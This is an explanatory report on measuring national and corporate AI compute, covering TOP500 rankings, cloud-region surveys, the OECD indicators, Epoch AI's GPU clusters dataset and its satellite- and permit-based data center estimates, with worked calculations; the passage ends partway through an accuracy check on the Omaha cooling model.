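TOP500 has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers every June and November since 1993. Operators enter by running a test called High Performance Linpack and sending in the result. Entry is voluntary, so the list covers only the machines that "happened to submit" results (The Next Platform, *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around*, 2025).

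In the test, a machine solves a large set of linear equations using 64-bit numbers. With *n* equations, this takes about ⅔*n*³ operations, and dividing by the running time gives the machine's speed. The data file for June 2026 from Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026) lists about 37.65 million equations for the leading machine, LineShine, which reached 2.198 exaFLOPS (an exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second). Its run therefore lasted about four and a half hours:

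⅔ × (3.765 × 10⁷)³ ÷ (2.198 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 16,200 seconds

This is a measured speed, unlike the theoretical peaks in Epoch AI's chip catalog. LineShine reached 80 percent of its peak.

The latest list came out on 16 November 2026. According to TOP500 (2026), the top ten had not changed since June. LineShine, in Shenzhen, was first, ahead of three American machines and a German one. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports that only 27 of the 500 systems were new, the fewest ever. The combined speed of all 500 rose by 4.4 percent in six months, to 19.57 exaFLOPS, a pace of about 9 percent a year. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has been growing about 2.5-fold a year.

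### Why most AI clusters are missing

Companies do appear on the list. The Italian oil company Eni has two machines in the top ten, and Microsoft's Eagle, part of its Azure cloud, is seventh. But Eagle is small by the standards of AI companies. TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) lists Eagle with 2,073,600 cores, which implies about 14,400 H100s, since the list counts each of an H100's 132 processing units as a core. At Eagle's speed per chip, about 56,000 H100s would beat LineShine, and about 500,000 would match all 500 machines combined. OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. The comparison is rough, because some newer AI chips are fast at 8-bit arithmetic but much slower at 64-bit.

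AI companies probably have little reason to enter. The test takes a cluster away from paying work for hours, and competitors can learn something about the cluster's size from the result. TOP500 acknowledged the gap in a statement quoted in ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). It said that growth had shifted to "AI factories" and put the five largest owners' share of AI compute at 71 percent, the same figure Epoch AI gives.

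The 64-bit test also skews comparisons of AI capacity, because it favors machines suited to scientific simulations, which often need 64-bit numbers, and AI training does not need them. Lux, a new American machine in 14th place, can do 317 petaFLOPS (0.317 exaFLOPS) at 64 bits and peaks at 20 exaFLOPS at 8 bits, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). The 8-bit peak is about 63 times the 64-bit figure.

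LineShine gains much less from shorter number formats because it has no accelerators. On a separate test that allows those formats, it came fourth in June at 7.92 exaFLOPS, only 3.6 times its main score. About 20,000 H100s running at 16 bits and 40 percent utilization would do as many operations per second. In November, 209 of the 500 machines had no accelerators.

### China's shrinking share

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins's *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024) cites country shares from the OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023), when China had 32 percent of the listed systems, the United States 25 percent and the European Union 21 percent. Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) lists only 30 systems for China, or 6 percent. Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026) reports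 that in November China had 18 systems and ranked seventh, while the United States had 163.

China's decline on the list in those years does not mean that it lost most of its supercomputers. The usual explanation is that Chinese centers largely stopped submitting results as the United States tightened its sanctions on them, and their older machines then dropped off as the minimum speed rose. In November, 27 new systems replaced 27 old ones, and at least 13 of those that left were Chinese, a count that takes into account one new Chinese system. ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) describes the new system, a China Telecom cloud system with Chinese processors and accelerators.

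China's share of total speed can also jump with a single entry. According to *Compute*, a chapter of the World Bank's 2025 report on digital progress, high-income countries had 97 percent of the list's capacity in June 2025. Middle-income countries other than China and India had 1 percent, which leaves about 2 percent for those two. A year later, the Chinese system LineShine entered the list at the top. It accounts for 11 percent of the November total.

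### Counting cloud regions

Lehdonvirta and colleagues, a team led from the Oxford Internet Institute, surveyed cloud regions instead. Cloud companies divide their services into regions, each a group of connected data centers near a particular city, and customers choose where their work runs. The companies' websites and customer interfaces show which chips are available in each region.

In October 2023, the researchers listed every cloud region run by Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. For each region, they recorded whether customers could rent any of five Nvidia chips: the V100 (from 2017), the A100, the H100, and the Chinese-market versions of the A100 and H100. No region offered the Chinese-market versions. The researchers left out Google's TPUs and other custom chips for practical reasons.

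They found 187 regions in 39 countries and territories, of which 101 regions in 30 countries had at least one of the chips. They then sorted countries into three groups:

- The "Compute North" had A100s or H100s, which suit training. It consisted of 17 countries, including China and the United States.
- The "Compute South" had only V100s, which are better suited to running finished models. It had 13 members, from Argentina to Switzerland.
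- The "Compute Desert" was the rest of the world, including nine countries that had cloud regions but none of the listed chips.

China had more cloud regions with GPUs than the United States, 27 to 22, but none of China's had H100s. Of the nine regions that did, eight were in the United States and one was in the Netherlands. Lehdonvirta and colleagues attribute China's lack of H100s to American export controls. They suggest that regions elsewhere mostly have older chips partly because developers can send training jobs to American regions with little loss of performance, whereas services such as voice assistants work better on chips close to their users.

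In a 2025 follow-up, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, added three European providers: Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud. The nine companies have about 70 percent of the global market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports the new counts:

| | 2023 survey | 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Providers | 6 | 9 |
| Cloud regions | 187 | 225 |
| Regions with AI chips | 101 | 132 |
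| Countries with AI chips | 30 | 33 |
| Countries with chips suited to training | 17 | 24 |
| Regions with AI chips, United States | 22 | 26 |
| Regions with AI chips, China | 27 | 22 |
| Regions with AI chips, European Union | 11 | 27 |

Some of these changes may not reflect new hardware. The EU's count more than doubled, but the later survey added three providers, all of them European. In 2023, Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Peru each had one region with GPUs, while the later survey found AI chips in Brazil but nowhere else in South America. Providers may have withdrawn their old V100s, or the researchers may have changed which chips they counted.

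Hawkins and colleagues also distinguish three levels of compute sovereignty: whether the data centers are in the country, whether a domestic company owns them, and whether a domestic company supplies the chips. An Amazon region in France that uses Nvidia chips would be French on the first level and American on the other two. In the survey, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have both local data centers and local providers, but the survey leaves out small local providers, which may matter in their home markets.

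### From regions to zones

The OECD adopted the method in October 2025 in *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, which Oxford researchers Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues wrote with OECD staff. Using the 2023 survey, the OECD's *The geography of AI compute* reports 101 cloud regions in OECD member countries. That number includes regions without GPUs, and it matches the 101 GPU regions worldwide only by coincidence.

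The OECD has since automated the collection. A program queries the providers' public interfaces and records the chips in each availability zone, a subdivision of a region. It covers Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Exoscale, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba, and the OECD plans to add Huawei, Oracle and others. The OECD sorts chips into four tiers:

| Tier | What the chips can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training, fine-tuning and inference | A100, H100, B300, Trainium2 |
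| 2 | Fine-tuning and inference | V100, A10, L4 |
| 3 | Inference only | T4, Inferentia |
| 4 | No AI work | P100, M60 |

Each zone gets the tier of its best chip, so one type of Tier 1 chip is enough for the top grade. Tier 1 is also so broad that a zone whose best chip is an A40, a 2020 model meant partly for graphics, gets the same grade as a zone with B300s, which are many times faster.

Another indicator divides the number of a country's zones in a given tier by its total number of zones. A country whose only zone offered an H100 would score 100 percent, while a country with H100s in 50 of its 100 zones would score 50 percent. The indicator measures the mix of a country's zones and is a poor basis for ranking countries by capacity.

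### Presence and quantity

All these surveys record whether a chip type is available in a region but not how many chips there are, so a region with ten chips counts the same as one with 100,000. Providers treat the quantities as highly confidential, and none of the ten experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed could or would give a number, although three worked for large cloud companies. Some of the experts said that certain regions had so few chips that only a few customers could use them at once.

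The OECD argues that the method is reliable, transparent and cheap. Anyone with a customer account can check whether a region offers H100s, whereas estimates of the quantity of compute depend on analysts' reports and assumptions about prices. The presence of suitable chips is also a reasonable starting point for some legal questions. A country with even one suitable region could require audits before anyone trains a model there. But if the region is small, developers could easily go elsewhere, so the country's influence depends on how much compute it has.

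Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that counting chips would probably strengthen their main findings, because the experts generally agreed that American regions had more chips of any given type. Epoch AI's estimates of where chips have gone since 2022 support this, and they also show that region counts can be misleading by themselves. By those estimates, the United States received about seven times as much compute as China, although the two countries had roughly equal region counts in both surveys and China was ahead in the first.

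Quantity would matter even more for countries with large private clusters, because a data center that a company builds for its own models does not appear in a cloud provider's list of regions. Country shares calculated from records of individual GPU clusters include some of this private capacity, but those records are far from complete.

### Finland in both datasets

Few countries have a faster machine than LUMI, a European public supercomputer in Finland with 11,912 AMD GPUs. It was 11th on the June 2026 TOP500 list, down from ninth in the previous edition, according to IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world’s most powerful supercomputer* (2026).

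In the 2023 cloud survey, however, Finland had one region and none of the listed chips. That put it in the Compute Desert, below Peru, which had one region with V100s. LUMI was already running, but the survey covered only commercial clouds and only Nvidia chips, and either limit would have excluded it. Lehdonvirta and colleagues acknowledge that LUMI may be a serious alternative to commercial clouds for AI development.

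Which result is more useful depends on the user. In 2023, a Finnish company could not have rented an H100 from any of the six providers in Finland, and the company could not have learned this from LUMI's rank. For a government that wanted to know whether public researchers could train a large model in their own country, LUMI mattered far more than the lack of cloud GPUs.

### How international bodies use the data

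The World Bank combined TOP500 with data on commercial data centers and cloud use to compare rich and poor countries. It called the findings "just indicative" because companies and governments publish so little. A few missing machines wouldn't change its broad conclusion that low-income countries have almost no computing capacity, but they could change a ranking of China against the United States.

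In Europe, the list also serves as evidence of progress. The Institute of Physics Belgrade notes that all the operational machines of EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing program, are on the June list, and calls this a milestone for technological sovereignty in AI. This is true of public research machines, but it provides little information about Europe's position in commercial AI.

The OECD publishes the cloud data on its AI policy website to help governments compare their infrastructure and find gaps. It also planned to use them in its AI Index, a set of 28 indicators published in February 2026. It warns governments not to treat the results as a definitive measure of success, since a country may reasonably choose to build a public supercomputer or rent capacity abroad.

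### Downloads and reuse terms

TOP500 offers its full list as a machine-readable XML file. The file's header lists the authors and date but no license, so anyone republishing the whole list should ask permission first. Each edition is dated, which makes results based on the list easier to reproduce than those based on Epoch AI's files.

The 2024 Oxford paper is under copyright with all rights reserved. It includes a table of country totals but not the 187 regional records behind them, so readers cannot trace a country's count to particular providers.

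Visitors can explore the OECD's cloud data on the data tab of its *AI Compute* page, which states no terms for reuse. OECD (2026) released the technical paper for its AI Index under CC BY 4.0, but that license applies to the paper, excluding any third-party material in it, and may not cover the cloud data.

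## The GPU clusters dataset: how it was compiled, partly anonymized and retired

TOP500 and the cloud surveys leave out most of the clusters that companies build for their own models. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues tried to record such clusters one by one in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The four researchers worked at Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Epoch AI maintained their dataset, first as "AI Supercomputers" and later as "GPU Clusters", and has since retired it.

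### From 20,000 web pages to 470 clusters

Pilz and colleagues wrote a program that searched Google for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster", repeating the searches for each 12-day window from January 2019 to March 2025. The searches returned over 20,000 web pages. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to list any clusters mentioned on each page, with the type and number of chips. Removing duplicates left about 2,500 candidates. The researchers collected more sources on each through Perplexity, an AI search service, then checked the candidates by hand. Epoch AI's staff checked over 500 records a second time, concentrating on large clusters, outliers and most of the Chinese ones.

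The researchers also checked TOP500, Epoch AI's list of notable models and a GPU rental marketplace. Two Chinese-speaking analysts searched for clusters in China and Hong Kong. Three of the Google queries named Nvidia chips (the V100, A100 and H100), which may have biased the results slightly toward those chips.

To be included, a cluster had to be on one continuous campus. Pilz and colleagues decided against a single-building limit because some clusters span several buildings. They also decided against counting any group of chips that can train a model together, wherever the chips are, because public reports almost never describe the network links this depends on. They included clusters without the fast networking that large training runs need, because an owner can add it later for about 10 to 20 percent of the cluster's cost. Epoch AI cited this broad coverage when it dropped the name "AI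 Supercomputers."

The full dataset had 825 records in March 2025, and the analysis used 470 of them:

| Step | Records |
|---|---|
| All records | 825 |
| Too slow, or otherwise outside the definition | −99 |
| Possible duplicates | −92 |
| Not clearly a single site | −36 |
| Low certainty | −15 |
| Planned but not yet running | −113 |
| Used in the analysis | 470 |

### The 1 percent rule

A cluster qualifies if, on the day it starts running, it has at least 1 percent of the speed of the fastest known cluster. Speed is the theoretical peak in the fastest of the 32-, 16- and 8-bit formats. In early 2019 the fastest cluster was Summit, a US government machine with 27,648 V100s, so about 280 V100s were enough to qualify. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 H100s and closely related H200s, and the threshold had risen to 2,000 H100 equivalents.

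The rule depends on knowing which cluster is the fastest. Pilz and colleagues list a Meta cluster with 24,576 H100s as the leader in June 2024, but Epoch AI's newer data on individual sites put Google's data center in Papillion at about 80,000 H100e that August. Pilz and colleagues had found only about 95,000 TPUs worldwide, mostly of an older and much slower version, so they must have missed most or all of this site. With Papillion as the leader, the threshold would have been about 800 H100e, more than three times the one based on the Meta cluster.

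For clusters that started after 2024, Epoch AI replaced the moving bar with a fixed one of 1,000 H100s, which was 1 percent of the leading cluster at the end of that year. The two bars have since moved far apart. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100e, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts this at 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2. One percent of Colossus 2 would therefore be:

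81,000 ÷ 0.07 × 0.01 ≈ 11,600 H100e

That is nearly 12 times the fixed threshold. A new cluster of 5,000 H100s would qualify for the dataset under the fixed rule but not under the original one. The choice of rule does not affect trends among the ten fastest clusters, but it does affect any count of clusters, because more owners can afford chips equivalent to 1,000 H100s as prices fall.

### Doubtful, duplicate and upgraded clusters

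Several fields help users decide which records to trust. The certainty field records how likely the annotator thought the cluster was to exist roughly as described, and the analysis kept only "Confirmed" and "Likely" records. Another field shows whether the sources clearly describe a single site. Companies often announce a chip total without saying whether the chips are all in one place, and Chinese computing zones sometimes report one figure for several campuses.

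If two records might describe the same cluster, annotators mark the one with less information as a possible duplicate. The threshold is a 25 percent chance according to the paper, but 20 percent according to Epoch AI's list of fields.

When an upgrade makes a cluster more than 20 percent faster or replaces most of its chips, annotators create a second record and link it to the first. Colossus, for example, had about 100,000 H100e in September 2024 and 200,000 by February 2025. Adding the two records together would give 300,000, so Pilz and colleagues drop the older record once the newer one takes effect. The rule leaves unclear how to record a cluster that grows in small steps, such as two 15 percent upgrades that together make it 32 percent faster.

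A cluster's recorded start date is often later than the actual one, perhaps by a few months, because annotators use the first date on which they can confirm that the cluster was running.

Most of the figures for power and cost are calculations. Of the 482 records in the public file, 80 have a reported power capacity and 28 have a reported cost. For the others, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the power each one needs and adds allowances for other equipment and for cooling. An H100 needs up to 700 watts, so for Colossus the calculation in the paper is:

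200,000 × 700 × 2.03 × 1.10 ≈ 313 megawatts

The 2.03 covers the rest of the servers and the network, and the 1.10 covers cooling and losses. Epoch AI's documentation uses 1.82 instead of 2.03, which would give 280 megawatts. Neither source explains the change.

Costs are less certain. For Frontier, a US government supercomputer, the formula gives $967 million, but the reported cost was about $620 million in 2025 dollars. Government laboratories often get large discounts, so the formula may work better for companies. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their cost figures are within a factor of three of the true cost 90 percent of the time.

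### Growth since 2019

To measure growth, Pilz and colleagues used the 57 clusters that ranked among the world's ten fastest at 16 bits when they started running, between January 2019 and March 2025:

| Measure | Growth per year | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2.54 times | 2.35 to 2.74 |
| Number of chips | 1.60 times | 1.45 to 1.78 |
| Speed per chip | 1.60 times | 1.49 to 1.71 |
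| Hardware cost | 1.92 times | 1.76 to 2.11 |
| Power | 1.95 times | 1.77 to 2.15 |

At this rate, speed doubles about every nine months. More chips and faster chips contributed equally. The paper also extends these trends to 2030.

The intervals reflect how closely the 57 clusters follow the trend line. They don't account for clusters the researchers never found or for the choice of starting year, which affects the estimate considerably. Colossus was about 57 times as fast as Summit, the leader in January 2019, which works out to growth of only 1.9 times a year over a little more than six years. The fitted trend is steeper because Summit was far ahead of most other leading clusters of its time. Pilz and colleagues found several other large systems from 2017 and 2018 that were well above the later trend, but they considered their data from before 2019 too thin to use. They could not tell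 whether those systems were exceptional or they had missed comparable ones from the next few years.

The leading company clusters grew by 2.7 times a year and the leading public ones by 1.9 times, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.022). Throughout the period, the largest company clusters were about ten times as fast as the largest known training runs required, assuming 40 percent utilization. The speed needed for those runs grew by 3.4 times a year, slightly faster than the clusters at 3.0 times, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

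The ownership and location figures cover all 470 clusters. Companies' share of total speed rose from less than 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025, while the public sector's share fell from about 60 percent to 15 percent. The rest belonged to mixed projects. In March 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the total and China about 15 percent.

The gap between the United States and China depends on the unit. In 16-bit speed, American clusters had 9.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s and Chinese clusters 1.9 × 10²⁰, a ratio of about 4.8. In H100-equivalents, the totals were 850,000 and 110,000, a ratio of about 7.7. The second ratio is larger, probably because many Chinese clusters use chips that have no fast 8-bit mode, and H100-equivalents undercount those chips. The figure in the paper's text, "almost 9 times", matches neither ratio.

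### What 15 percent coverage allows

Pilz and colleagues estimate that they found 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity in clusters of this kind. With so much missing, the shares in the dataset put only very loose limits on the true ones. Suppose the dataset covers a fraction *c* of the world's capacity, and a country has a share *s* of what the dataset covers. If none of the missing capacity is in that country, its true share is *c* × *s*. If all of it is there, the true share is *c* × *s* + (1 − *c*). At 15 percent coverage, the limits are:

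| Group | Share in the dataset | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 11% | 96% |
| China | 15% | 2% | 87% |
| Companies | 80% | 12% | 97% |

The extremes are unrealistic because they would require every missing cluster to be in the same group. Even so, the shares mean little unless the missing clusters resemble the ones in the dataset.

A single cluster can also shift the shares. Colossus accounts for about a sixth of the dataset's total speed. Without it, the American share would fall to about 70 percent and the Chinese share would rise to about 19 percent.

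### Evidence that the sample is representative

The paper's appendix compares the dataset with four outside sources, the first of which is chip production. The researchers estimate that the dataset covers 20 to 37 percent of all H100s, including the similar H200s, but less than 4 percent of Google's TPUs and almost none of the chips Nvidia made for China. The H100 range seems to come from an earlier count, since the 830,000 such chips in the dataset would be 18 to 33 percent of estimated production. This pattern of coverage makes sense because Nvidia and AMD want publicity for their customers' projects, while Google uses its TPUs itself and has less reason to advertise them.

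The second comparison covers eight large companies. The dataset includes 149,000 of the 350,000 H100s attributed to Meta, but only 8,000 of ByteDance's roughly 310,000 chips of that generation, and none of Tencent's 230,000. Because coverage is uneven across companies, Pilz and colleagues left companies and chip types out of their main analysis. They list shares by chip model and manufacturer in an appendix, but caution that these are probably not representative.

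In the third, they checked whether the dataset includes the clusters behind the 25 largest training runs known in March 2025. They found a plausible match for 12. Three of those clusters are in the dataset only because someone described the training run, so they are not evidence of how well the search finds clusters. That leaves nine matches out of 25, and some of these are educated guesses about where a model was trained.

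The last comparison is the most useful for the country shares. The market research firm IDC had estimated China's total 16-bit computing speed for each year:

| End of year | Chinese clusters in the dataset (FLOP/s) | IDC's total for China (FLOP/s) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.05 × 10¹⁹ | 7.50 × 10¹⁹ | 14% |
| 2021 | 1.88 × 10¹⁹ | 1.55 × 10²⁰ | 12% |
| 2022 | 3.46 × 10¹⁹ | 2.60 × 10²⁰ | 13% |
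| 2023 | 4.18 × 10¹⁹ | 4.17 × 10²⁰ | 10% |
| 2024 | 1.46 × 10²⁰ | 7.25 × 10²⁰ | 20% |

If coverage of China is about the same as coverage of the world, China's share in the dataset should be about right. If the two differ, users can correct the share:

true share = share in the dataset × world coverage ÷ coverage of the country

If the dataset covers 20 percent of China and 10 to 20 percent of the world, China's true share would be between 7.5 and 15 percent. That range is much narrower than 2 to 87 percent, and it fits Epoch AI's customs-based estimates of about 10 percent for China and 72 percent for the United States.

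These estimates depend on IDC's figure. It includes some chips outside the researchers' definition, so the real coverage of Chinese clusters is probably a little higher and China's share a little lower. But IDC may have missed smuggled chips, which would make the estimated share too low. Pilz and colleagues found no comparable total for the United States or any other country, so the paper's evidence for the American share is less direct.

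The case for the companies' share is stronger. Governments usually publish details of their supercomputers, while companies often keep theirs private, so most of the missing clusters probably belong to companies. If so, their real share is above 80 percent. The evidence for China's apparent rise to about 40 percent of the total in early 2022 is much weaker, and the researchers say the rise may only reflect gaps in their data.

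### Why the Chinese records have no names

Epoch AI's public file omits names and source links for clusters in mainland China and Hong Kong and rounds their figures to one significant digit. The paper also leaves out how the researchers found these clusters. They were concerned that the sources would disappear. Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had been taken down or replaced with malware, and Epoch AI had seen reports that attention from American think tanks was making Chinese organizations less open.

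Rounding has little effect on a national total, because errors in different records mostly cancel out, but the figure for a single cluster can be up to a third too high or too low. A cluster recorded at 10,000 H100e could have anything from 9,500 to just under 15,000, and one with 15,000 would be recorded as 20,000.

The missing names are a bigger loss. Only 284 of the 482 public records (59 percent) name an owner, and about the same number give a chip type or a source. The anonymized clusters probably account for most of the gaps. Outsiders can't check these records against the original announcements, look for duplicates or match them with other datasets. They also can't tell which Chinese companies are building the most, or whether a cluster runs on imported or domestic chips. Epoch AI may give trusted researchers the full data on request, but their readers still couldn't check the results.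 Outsiders therefore have to trust much of the data behind China's share, one of the dataset's most politically sensitive numbers.

Pilz and colleagues also looked at whether secrecy had damaged the data. In the years around 2020, announcements of new Chinese supercomputers often led to American sanctions against the organizations involved, and American controls on chip exports followed in October 2022. The number of Chinese clusters the researchers could add fell in 2021 and 2022 but recovered in 2024, and the dataset's coverage stayed between 10 and 20 percent of IDC's totals throughout. They concluded that Chinese owners may have become more secretive but that this had not reduced coverage. However, the comparison can't detect clusters that owners also hid from IDC. The paper cites an estimate that Chinese companies may have smuggled in more than 100,000 AI chips in one year, and the buyers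 of those chips have good reason to keep them secret.

### Retirement in 2026

Epoch AI now marks the dataset as deprecated, meaning that it is still available but people should no longer rely on it. The notice directs visitors to Epoch AI's newer database of AI data centers but gives no date or reason for the deprecation. The September 2025 version of the dataset's page, Pilz, Rahman and colleagues' *GPU Clusters* (2025), has no such notice, but a copy from 24 April 2026 does. Epoch AI lists the last update as 13 March 2026, so it probably retired the dataset around then.

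The likely reason appears in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which launched the new database that November. The clusters dataset relied mainly on company disclosures and media reports, whereas Epoch AI can now check a site's capacity itself using satellite images and building permits. The newer method may also have reduced the need for anonymity, because a company can't delete a satellite image as easily as a web page. Epoch AI publishes the name, city, owner and likely chip types of Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, for example.

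Readers can easily miss that the dataset is out of date. The page with the notice still says that major clusters should be added within a month of their announcement. In October 2026, the overview in Epoch AI's *Data on GPU clusters* (2025) still described the file as "refreshed daily" and invited researchers to cite it. A cluster marked as planned may since have opened, changed size or been canceled, and nobody is now updating its record.

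Some people were already misreading the data. Voronoi, a chart website, reports that ten leading countries "operate" 496 major clusters with a combined 79 million H100e. Chip makers had delivered only about 15 million by late 2025, according to Epoch AI, so the total almost certainly includes planned clusters. *Compute Power by Geography*, a visual essay based on the public file, says that the United States has 77.6 percent of the world's 16-bit computing speed and China 10.8 percent. Those are shares of the combined speed of the 482 clusters in the file, most of which come from the 10 to 20 percent that the researchers could find.

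Older work based on the dataset remains usable for the period it covers, and its results should be easier to reproduce now that the file has stopped changing. Epoch AI also uses the dataset to find candidates for the new database, including OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). *Data Center Data Sources*, which documents a tracker of data centers and their government approvals, lists both Epoch AI datasets as the tracker's baseline.

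The new database is only a partial substitute for researchers who need current figures. It concentrates on sites that opened in 2024 or later and will eventually have about 100 megawatts of IT power, enough for roughly 70,000 H100s and their servers. Most university and government clusters are far smaller, and the database covers little of the history from 2019 to 2023. It also records whole data centers, which may contain several clusters. If researchers joined the two series, sizes would jump around 2024 partly because Epoch AI changed what it counts.

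## AI data centers measured from satellite images and permits

In the database that replaced its clusters dataset, Epoch AI defines an AI data center as one or more buildings that are near each other, have the same hardware owner or facility operator, and run chips specialized for AI. The buildings should usually be less than 10 kilometers apart, but they don't need to be networked together.

At the start of December 2026, the database had 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. An apparently newer copy of the main page from Epoch AI lists 99 sites and 15.7 gigawatts.

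### Finding and recognizing a site

Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides the work into discovery, research and analysis. Staff learn of new sites from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. Sometimes they know only the county, as when they read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched satellite images for freshly cleared land there, found some large buildings and matched them to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in an Ohio business park, staff also found new Amazon and Microsoft data centers there.

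From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse or factory. The clearest difference is the cooling equipment, rectangular units with fans on top that sit on the roof or beside the building. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so the type, number and size of these units indicate how much power the computers can draw. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in rows along the building, and their combined capacity often matches the data center's peak power. A substation shows that the site has a grid connection. In the United States it is usually an open gray slab with boxes and cables, while in China it is often in its own building.

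Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite are frequent enough to show when a company clears land or finishes a roof, but they are too coarse for counting fans. Counting fans requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less. The Federation of American Scientists says commercial images cost roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Epoch AI also uses some drone footage, including thermal images.

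Permits provide some information missing from satellite images. Data centers normally need an air quality permit for their diesel backup generators, which lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. The application may also include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. The largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup capacity than peak power, so an estimate based on generators alone would be too low. Companies also publish some figures themselves. Crusoe, the developer of OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, gave the site's power capacity and number of chips in a report on its own activities.

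### Which sites qualify

Epoch AI sets no fixed minimum size for data centers. It mostly adds the sites with the most computing capacity first, but accepts sites with less capacity outside the United States to balance coverage. With a few exceptions, a site must start operating in 2024 or later. Planned sites qualify only if construction has begun and they have a significant chance of completion, which limits most projections to the next two or three years.

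The minimum size for inclusion is lower outside the United States, so a data center in Malaysia could qualify at a size that would be too small in Texas. This makes the number of sites a poor basis for comparing countries. Even the total capacity recorded for each country depends partly on where staff have searched so far.

### From fans to power and from power to chips

To estimate cooling capacity, Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model uses the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans, and its floor area. Two formulas then give the site's power:

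IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for the heat that the cooling units also remove from lights and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a facility's total power to its IT power. Engineers usually calculate it from average consumption, but here it is based on peak capacities. The default is 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other operators.

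The next formula converts IT power to a number of chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the other parts of a server, such as ordinary processors and memory. The IT overhead, set at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. For Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 Blackwell chips, the product of the two is about 1.74. Epoch AI uses the same 1.74 for other companies' servers. If a company has disclosed how many chips it installed, staff calculate the IT power from that number instead, because they trust the result more than an estimate from cooling. Finally, they convert the chip count to H100-equivalents.

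The database also gives a capital cost for every site, but this is just the IT power multiplied by $38 billion per gigawatt, of which $26 billion is for computing equipment. The rate is the same for every owner, country and type of chip, so the cost column can't show whether a site full of Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia was cheaper to build per gigawatt than one full of Nvidia chips in Texas.

### One building at Abilene

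The Abilene campus is the first site of Stargate, a data center project of OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. It has eight similar buildings. Epoch AI found six values for the total power of one building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147 as the most trustworthy. With a PUE of 1.4, the IT power is:

147 ÷ 1.4 = 105 megawatts

A B200, the Blackwell chip in the first two buildings, draws up to 1.2 kilowatts:

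105,000 ÷ (1.2 × 1.74) ≈ 50,300 chips

The chip estimate for Abilene is very close to the 50,000 Blackwell chips per building that Crusoe disclosed, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). It would range from about 47,500 chips to about 65,000, depending on which of the six power values is used. Abilene is an unusually easy case because Crusoe had reported the power as well as the number of chips.

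Nvidia's data sheet for the 72-chip rack lists 720 petaFLOPS at 8 bits (a petaFLOPS is 10¹⁵ operations per second). That figure assumes sparsity, so the dense speed per chip is:

720 ÷ 72 ÷ 2 = 5 petaFLOPS

The H100's dense speed is 1.979 petaFLOPS, so each 5-petaFLOPS chip counts as 5 ÷ 1.979 ≈ 2.53 H100 equivalents (H100e). One building has about 127,000 H100e, and all eight have about 1.02 million. The recorded total for the site is 1,018,696 H100e, which is what 50,400 chips per building, or exactly 700 racks of 72 chips, would give.

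The power assumption also agrees with a vendor's specification. Epoch AI's figures for the chip and the server overhead imply about 132 kilowatts per rack, and Supermicro lists an operating power of 125 to 135 kilowatts for the same type of rack that it sells.

The chips in the other six buildings are less certain. Epoch AI assumes that they are the newer B300, partly because the buildings' cooling units are slightly larger and partly because B300 sales were growing at the time. The records list the B300 as equally fast at 8 bits, but it uses more power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip ownership dataset allows 2,258 watts of IT power per B300, so the 50,400 chips in a building would need 114 megawatts. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives every building 103 megawatts, which matches Oracle's statement that six of the buildings have 618 megawatts. That would be enough for only about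 45,600 chips per building, which would lower the campus total by 7 percent. Either the chips draw less than 2,258 watts each or Oracle installed fewer of them.

### How accurate the estimates are

Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, provided a good test of the cooling model. One building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and from these the model estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit gave the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By the industry's standard conversion, three gallons per minute correspond to one cooling ton, or 4,396 watts:

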